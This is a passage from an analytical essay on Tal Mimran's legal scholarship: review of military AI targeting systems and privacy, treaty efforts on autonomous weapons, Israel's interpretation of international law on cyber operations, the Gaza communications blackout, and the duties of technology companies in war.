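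They apply the idea to three technologies:

- Autonomous weapons need a constant supply of data on how people behave, from facial and gait recognition to phone records. The chapter's example is the US drone programme in Pakistan, which watched large areas for "patterns of life" that suggested membership of a terrorist group.
- Cyber operations can involve mass surveillance or data theft, and can also leave civilian computers easier for others to break into.
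- Human enhancement, such as a link between a soldier's brain and a machine, worries them most because it reaches into the body and mind. They ask whether a soldier can remove the device, whether it stops recording off duty, and whether anyone under military orders can freely consent to it.

The reviewer would first map the possible interferences with privacy, then assess the safeguards, and finally consider whether anything, such as national security, justifies using the technology despite the remaining harm. For autonomous weapons, the review might lead to a protocol on what data the army may collect and how long it may keep them. Mimran and Shany accept that reviewers would need a way to measure harm to privacy, and compare this to a Red Cross project that tried to find measurable indicators for the health effects of weapons.

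Marko Milanovic, a human rights lawyer, singled out the chapter as especially novel in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* (2023), a discussion of the book in the International Review of the Red Cross. Jelena Pejic, a former legal adviser to the Red Cross, was more doubtful about the human rights approach in general. She said that little binding human rights law on data protection applies worldwide, and that the non-binding norms rarely fit the conditions of war. Article 17 binds the states that have joined the covenant, so her objection is strongest against the detailed standards a reviewer would need in order to apply the article.

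The scope of Article 36 is a problem here too, because a strict reading would exclude data collection for decision support, as Väljataga (2025) notes in *Complementary, but imperfect*, a presentation on privacy in military activities. Such a reading would leave out most of what matters about Lavender. A system that scores people on their phones, addresses and WhatsApp groups presumably needs such data on a large part of Gaza's population, very few of whom are militants. The chapter's argument fits Lavender better than it fits most autonomous weapons, yet Mimran has barely used it in his writing on the IDF's systems. The February 2024 post mentions privacy only briefly, as an example of why a review might need several kinds of expert and in a reference to "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy into a technology from the start.

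### Bans, declarations and export controls

A legal review can apply only existing rules, and Mimran wants more of them. He and Dahan propose a ban on AI decisions made without human input, which is far from Israel's official position. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Israel said that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons and that international law does not require "human control" over weapons. Israel sees such control only as something that may help an army follow the law.

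He is less clear about how a ban would come about. He and Dahan want two voluntary initiatives to "lead the way", though neither can prohibit anything: the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, and a US-led political declaration on military AI and autonomy. Successive REAIM summits have produced outcome documents, but Human Rights Watch complains that these initiatives discuss "responsibility" only in the abstract, which may obscure duties that states already have. It wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on other military AI. The moratorium would cover the Gospel and Lavender, which Mimran would allow as long as people properly check their suggestions.

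Mimran told PKU Financial Review in December 2023 that states differ too much in their values to agree on new rules, and he doubted that anything would change soon unless AI caused a disaster. The bar for banning a weapon outright is also high. Until states agree, he would concentrate on applying existing law.

So far he has been right about the politics. The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus among its 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. More than 100 states had wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a report in The Guardian. CNA's *Nations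 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the US and Russia. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), but their outcome may not be legally binding.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for landmines in the 1990s. It would bind only the states that joined, and Israel has already told the UN that it opposes such efforts. That makes voluntary declarations look more attractive, though a declaration that commits its signatories to very little won't protect many civilians either.

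Mimran also wants companies, academics and civil society to help write the rules. He includes companies because they build the technology and know what problems existing controls cause, a theme he later took up in his article on Microsoft in Ukraine. But he warns against giving companies too much authority. Human Rights Watch finds that suppliers amplify the claim that armies must adopt AI urgently, which is a reason to take his warning seriously.

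Mimran is sceptical of export control, the one binding tool that many states already have. The state that licenses a company's exports may also be its customer. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, is not a binding treaty and has limited membership. Chips and encryption tools have so many civilian uses that a broad definition hampers ordinary business, while a narrow one misses important technology. Software also crosses borders far more easily than tanks do, and a company can operate from several countries. NSO, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, is subject to export rules in Bulgaria, Cyprus and Israel. More fundamentally, export rules do not restrict what an army does with its own software, such as the Gospel.

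Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the Gospel, because it only advises commanders. Mimran and his co-authors pointed out in February 2024 that the UN experts' talks on autonomous weapons do not cover such software. States discussed military AI more broadly in Geneva in June 2026, in informal exchanges that the UN General Assembly had called for. Human Rights Watch used the exchanges to ask states for common practices on testing and legal review, which is close to what Mimran has wanted since 2022.

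## Cyber operations and Israel's reading of international law

Mimran wrote about cyberattacks before he wrote about targeting software, and in both areas a lot depends on what a legal term covers. Hackers have to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, as a bomber crew would, only if their hack counts as an "attack", just as the Gospel requires review under Article 36 only if it is a means of warfare.

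Mimran and Shany began their December 2020 article with the hacking of Israel's water system that April. Israeli officials said Iran had tried to change the chlorine levels, and Israel reportedly responded with a cyberattack on Iranian port facilities. According to Good Authority's *How the cyberwar between Iran and Israel has intensified*, the head of Israel's cyber directorate called the events of that spring a "changing point in the history of modern cyberwarfare".

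Attacks on three Israeli companies followed at the end of the year. A group called Black Shadow stole clients' private information from the insurer Shirbit. When Shirbit refused to pay a ransom, the group announced that it had started selling the data. Another group, Pay2Kitten, took client data from Amital Data, which makes logistics software. It asked for no money, so observers suspected that it wanted to map the supply chain behind Israel's critical infrastructure. Pay2Kitten also leaked material on a chip from Habana Labs, an AI company that Intel owns. Israeli experts linked both groups to Iran, though the government had not publicly blamed any state.

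### Schöndorf's speech

On 8 December 2020, Israel's deputy attorney general for international law spoke at the US Naval War College. Roy Schöndorf (2020), in *Israel's perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues*, explained in detail for the first time how Israel thinks the law applies to cyber operations. His main positions were these:

- A cyber operation can be an illegal use of force if its expected result is physical damage, injury or death. His example was hacking a railway's controls to make trains collide. A state that suffers an armed attack by cyber means may defend itself with cyber or conventional weapons.
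- Under IHL, an operation is an "attack" only if its expected result is death, injury or more than trivial physical damage.
- Territorial sovereignty is a legal rule, but it is unclear whether a state breaks it by hacking into computers in another country.
- The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in its core internal affairs. A state that manipulates a foreign election, or stops one from taking place, breaks the rule.
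- Due diligence, the idea that states should take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states, is not binding in cyberspace.
- Attribution, or working out who carried out an operation, is a factual matter, and a state may keep its evidence secret.
- A state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts in response to another state's illegal act, and does not always have to give notice first.

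In EJIL: Talk!'s *Israel's cautious perspective on international law in cyberspace*, the international lawyer Michael Schmitt called these positions legally cautious and occasionally surprising.

Mimran and Shany thought Israel was turning to law because its older approach of combining better defences with covert retaliation was no longer enough. Legal arguments could support public accusations and sanctions, and might persuade states to restrain themselves and to control hackers on their territory. They left open whether the legal approach would work better.

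Mimran and Shany present the attacks on companies as part of the reason for Israel's turn to law, but their explanation fits the April attack better. Shirbit acknowledged its breach only a week before the speech, the Habana leak came after it, and Schöndorf said that officials had been developing Israel's views for several years. The content of the speech fits the company attacks even less well than the timing does, because it gave Israel little new to say about them. Under Israel's test, adding enough chlorine to drinking water to poison people would be a use of force, but stealing an insurer's files would not. The theft probably isn't unlawful intervention either, since it doesn't coerce the Israeli government.

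They also report that Schöndorf questioned whether the traditional reading of non-intervention was adequate. In the transcript, he is more conservative. He restated the rule's high threshold, suggested that the rule could cover help for armed groups operating in cyberspace, and agreed with American officials about elections.

### Whether a hack is an "attack" and data an "object"

One of the two especially controversial positions concerns whether an operation that stops something from working without breaking it counts as an "attack". Schöndorf said that loss of function alone is not enough, because lawyers have never treated electronic jamming or economic sanctions as attacks. But an operation may be an attack if the loss of function is expected to cause physical damage, for example if hackers cut the power at a military airfield and can expect an aircraft to crash.

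The other dispute is over whether computer data counts as an object, since IHL protects civilian objects. Schöndorf said that only tangible things can be objects. On that view, deleting a company's records would be an attack only if it could be expected to cause physical harm, for example because the records controlled a machine.

The usual reference work on these questions is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding restatement of cyber law by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre brought together. Its position on data is close to Israel's, but its view of what counts as an attack is somewhat broader. France takes a much broader view on both questions.

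| | Is loss of function an attack? | Are data an object? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Only if it results from or leads to physical damage | No |
| Tallinn Manual | Most of the experts say yes if the repair requires new physical parts | Most of the experts say no |
| France | Yes, even if the loss is temporary | Civilian data can be |

A hack during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran illustrates the difference. A group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, an Iranian bank. *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War* (Corn 2025) recounts that customers could not withdraw cash or use their cards, and that petrol stations that relied on the bank for payments had problems too. On Israel's reading the hack was not an attack, so the rule of proportionality didn't require the hackers to weigh the harm to customers. On France's reading it was an attack, so the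 hackers would have to show that the bank was a military objective, perhaps because it reportedly serves Iran's armed forces, and then that the harm to ordinary customers was not excessive.

Many observers consider Predatory Sparrow pro-Israeli, and some suspect that the Israeli government helps or controls it. Corn calls the evidence inconclusive. But if Israel was involved, its narrow definition was very convenient.

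Israel's reading is a reasonable interpretation of rules that states wrote with bombs and shells in mind. It also has odd results, since burning out a few servers could be an attack, while wiping the records of every Bank Sepah customer is not. Schöndorf softened this by saying that some duties cover all military operations, including those that don't count as attacks. Armies may not blatantly disregard danger to civilians, and they must respect and protect medical units.

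Israel does not appear to have revised its position since 2020, though its wording on sovereignty has become firmer. CCDCOE's *National position of Israel (2020)* relies on the speech, and Articles of War's *Firewalls and Fault Lines* (2025) treats the same narrow reading of "attack" and view of due diligence as current. On sovereignty, Schöndorf declined to take a definitive position in the wider debate, while *Israel's approach on the Application of International Law to Cyberspace*, from Israel's mission in Geneva, calls respect for territorial sovereignty a "firmly-entrenched legal rule". It still says that applying the rule to cyber operations raises difficulties, so the practical difference is small.

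### The cost of high thresholds

Mimran returned to Israel's position in *Cyberspace*, published in Articles of War in November 2023. The security company Check Point had found a 52% increase in cyberattacks in the first weeks of the Gaza war, particularly on government and security bodies. Hackers took The Jerusalem Post's website down for two days by flooding it with requests. Others tried to erase files with a program called BiBi, after Benjamin Netanyahu's nickname, but most of those attempts failed.

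He argued that Israel could not call many of these operations breaches of IHL, because it had said publicly that the relevant rules did not cover them. In his view, Israel probably accepts this disadvantage because it trusts its own cyber defences and wants freedom of action for its own operations. This is less flattering than the 2020 account, in which law was mainly something Israel could use against its attackers.

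One of his examples is a leak of students' personal information from Ono Academic College, a private college in Israel. Under Israel's reading, the leak was not an attack, because nothing physical broke, and the records were not a protected object, because they were data. The students might not be much better protected under France's reading. Copying and publishing a file leaves it intact, so even if the file is a protected object, it is hard to say that anyone damaged it. The BiBi malware is a better test of the disagreement, because erasing a civilian company's files could be an unlawful attack under France's reading but not under Israel's.

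In the other example, a group called AnonGhost exploited a flaw in Red Alert, an app that warns Israelis of incoming rockets, to send a message that a "nuclear bomb is coming". The case for calling this an attack under Israel's test is slightly stronger than Mimran suggests, because the test covers expected injuries as well as damage, and people can get hurt running for a shelter. But a court would probably find the link between one false message and such injuries too remote. If the hackers had instead blocked real warnings during a barrage, people would have been in the open when the rockets landed, which is much closer to Schöndorf's airfield example.

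IHL also bans threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The fake alert was meant to frighten people, but AnonGhost announced a nonexistent bomb rather than threatening to launch one, so it isn't clear that the ban applies.

Other parts of international law only partly fill the gap. INSS's *Operations in Cyberspace from the Perspective of International Law* points out that operations below the level of an attack may still be illegal, for example as interference in another state's affairs. But that rule binds states, and Israel would have to show that a state such as Iran was behind the hackers and that they were trying to coerce the Israeli government. A leak of student records almost certainly doesn't meet the second requirement.

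Because Israel has said that due diligence isn't binding, it can't invoke that duty against a foreign government that lets hackers work from its territory. That leaves mostly criminal law. Israel belongs to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and cooperates with other countries on prosecutions, which helps if the hackers live in a country that will arrest them.

Mimran's conclusion that Israel "cannot invoke IHL" against many operations is therefore mostly right. Israel could still invoke the duties that cover all military operations, especially if the target were a hospital, but it has given up the ability to invoke the most important rules.

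### The Gaza blackout

The same post examines what Israel did to Gaza's communications. On 27 October 2023, as the ground operation expanded, Gaza lost most of its internet connection for about 34 hours. Connectivity then stayed at around 15% of its normal level, and further blackouts followed. The head of the World Health Organization said ambulances could not reach the wounded during the blackout. The Palestine Red Crescent Society reported losing all contact with its Gaza operations room. Anera, an American relief organisation, criticised the blackout.

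Mimran accepts that the blackout seems to have prevented some medical teams from working for a time. In Israel's defence, he says that Israel did not intend to attack medical staff or facilities, that protecting its troops is a legitimate consideration, and that the blackout was temporary. He also says that Israel was trying to meet medical needs.

The point about intention doesn't help Israel much. Schöndorf himself says that armies have to consider the danger to civilians even in operations that are not attacks. Anyone who cuts off communications for thirty-four hours in a territory under bombardment can foresee that wounded people will be unable to call an ambulance and that some may bleed to death.

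Mimran is more critical on humanitarian relief, which the parties to a conflict must allow through quickly and without obstruction. He writes that Israel should have found legal and practical solutions before the blackout, such as technical arrangements. These would presumably have included a separate line for ambulances and aid agencies. The criticism is serious, but he also assures readers that Israel is aware of the problem and working on it.

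He also thinks Israel could still warn civilians before attacks, because the IDF uses leaflets, text messages, phone calls and television as well as social media, and many of these need no internet. But this was a telecommunications blackout, and people without a phone signal can't receive calls or texts. Television needs electricity, which was scarce in Gaza by then. Leaflets still work, but they are poorly suited to warning one apartment block ten minutes before an attack.

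His most original suggestion is that Israel may have a duty to keep Gaza connected to the internet. The Tallinn Manual says that the internet is not an object indispensable to civilians' survival, a category that includes food and water supplies. Mimran replies that people in Gaza depend on it to find their families, reach medical help and arrange to move somewhere safer. Israeli companies provide part of Gaza's internet service and infrastructure.

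He draws an analogy with *Al-Bassiouni*, a 2008 case in which Israel's Supreme Court recognised a duty to supply Gaza with electricity. The court held that the occupation had ended, but that decades of Israeli control had left Gaza dependent on Israel for electricity. Mimran suggests that if dependence can create a duty to supply electricity, it might also create a duty to supply internet access.

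The analogy would give Gazans less than it seems to. In *Al-Bassiouni* the court rejected the petition and allowed the state to reduce fuel and electricity supplies, as long as it met essential humanitarian needs. Applied to communications, the ruling would guarantee a minimum service for hospitals, ambulances and relief work, and perhaps emergency calls, but not normal service for everyone. A near-total blackout would still be hard to reconcile with the ruling. Mimran himself says no legal rule obliged Israel to supply the electricity, so another court could easily decline to extend the decision. He adds that if the IDF gained effective control of Gaza, the law of occupation would increase Israel's duties and might require it to facilitate internet and mobile access.

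### Israel and Iran compared

Mimran's article *Between Israel and Iran* (2023, according to Sapir College's *Lecturers Page Dr. Mimran Tal*) deals with Middle Eastern attitudes to law in cyberspace. Iran published its position in July 2020, five months before Schöndorf's speech. Johansson's *Definitional doom* (2021), an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, compares the two statements in detail.

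Iran's general staff set a low threshold for violations of non-intervention and sovereignty, so that even small intrusions are illegal. That lets Iran condemn almost anything foreign hackers do to it, and justify a response. Israel sets a high threshold, which most of its own operations don't reach. On the use of force, however, both states focus on physical effects. Schmitt, whom Johansson cites, thinks Iran is cautious there because it doesn't want to give the US a legal pretext to attack. Mimran noted in 2023 that Iran also has reservations about applying IHL to cyberspace at all.

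Johansson thinks Israel may have spoken mainly to offer the region an alternative to Iran's position. That explains the timing about as well as Mimran and Shany's account, and both could be true. She concludes that the statements allow each country to behave much as it did before. She writes that Iran broke its own rule within weeks of publishing its statement by sending threatening messages to American voters.

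She goes too far in saying that Israel requires physical damage before it will recognise unlawful intervention, since Schöndorf said that manipulating an election result would be a clear violation. Her broader point is sound, though, and supports Mimran's argument about freedom of action. Israel has strong offensive capabilities and chose rules that restrict them very little, while Iran's rules strengthen its complaints about foreign interference.

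### Duties for technology companies

Schöndorf cited the private ownership of most of cyberspace as a reason not to impose due diligence on states. Mimran responds to the same fact by asking whether large technology companies should have a greater part in discussions of cyber law and in running the mechanisms that deal with digital risks. According to his profile at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, international law mainly addresses states, but states increasingly depend on these companies for critical infrastructure, new dual-use technology and cyber defence. *Microsoft in Ukraine: Reflections on New Duty Holders in International Law*, which he published in 2025 in the University of Pennsylvania Journal of International Law's *Contemporary Conflicts*, came out of this project.

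The war in Ukraine is a strong example of his point. In *Building the digital front line*, a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Schroeder (2025) calls the support technology companies gave Ukraine essential and often irreplaceable. A company in that position can affect the course of a war, and it seems strange that so little of the law deals with it.

In Mimran's project, technology companies both have duties and help to write them. Kilovaty (2020), in *Privatized Cybersecurity Law*, warns that such companies have already taken on the role of international lawmakers, gradually and informally. Microsoft would have good reason to prefer duties that it already meets. Shany (2025), in *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, critically examines three attempts to extend human rights law, which fits the digital world awkwardly, to these companies.

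Duties for companies would also affect Israel. In the Abolitionist Law Center's *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (2025), lawyers told Microsoft that its services to the Israeli military and intelligence agencies exposed the company and its executives to criminal and civil liability. They alleged that the technology supports genocide, war crimes and unlawful surveillance of Palestinians. These are accusations in a letter, not a court's findings. But if Microsoft's role in Ukraine is a reason to give it legal duties, so is its work for Israel. Such duties can't apply only when a company helps the side that Western governments support.

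Employees also face a risk. Corn explains that civilian hackers lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and that the infrastructure they use may become a military target. The same could apply to a company's engineers if they went beyond maintaining an army's networks and helped it carry out operations. Geneva Academy (2025) urges both companies and hackers to be aware of these risks and of their obligations under IHL.

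### Hybrid war

Mimran's most recent writing on cyber operations is more about politics than law. *From missiles to malware, hybrid war is rewriting global security*, an October 2025 essay he wrote with Daphna Canetti and Gal Dor, describes hybrid war as a coordinated mix of conventional force, hacking and disinformation. Canetti heads a political psychology laboratory at the University of Haifa, and Dor is a doctoral candidate there. The three write that groups linked to Iran timed cyberattacks to coincide with physical escalation, and that groups affiliated with Israel attacked Iranian ports, fuel systems and financial infrastructure.

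They think analysts pay too little attention to the psychological harm of cyberattacks. According to their research, even attacks that kill nobody cause fear, anger and anxiety, which reduce trust and speed up political radicalisation. They want governments to coordinate cyber and conventional deterrence, counter disinformation, protect hospitals and alert systems such as Red Alert, agree on international norms, and train leaders through crisis simulations.

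The essay gives no figures for the psychological effects, and it exaggerates the physical ones when it says that malware can paralyse a city "as surely as a missile". In 2023 Mimran had been much calmer, writing that Israel seemed confident it could deal with cyber threats relatively well. The essay's emphasis on fear is more persuasive, since Corn cites assessments that the effects of pro-Iranian operations during the June 2025 war were mostly psychological.

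This makes Israel's legal position harder to defend. If the main harm from hacking is fear and distrust, a definition of "attack" that requires injury or physical damage excludes most of that harm. The essay doesn't discuss that definition. It focuses mainly on protecting democracies, although some of the costliest hacks of the war were against Iran. The day after the Bank Sepah operation, Predatory Sparrow said it had struck Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and about $90 million ended up in wallets from which nobody could recover it. International norms strict enough to forbid a fake nuclear alert in Israel would probably forbid the Nobitex hack too.
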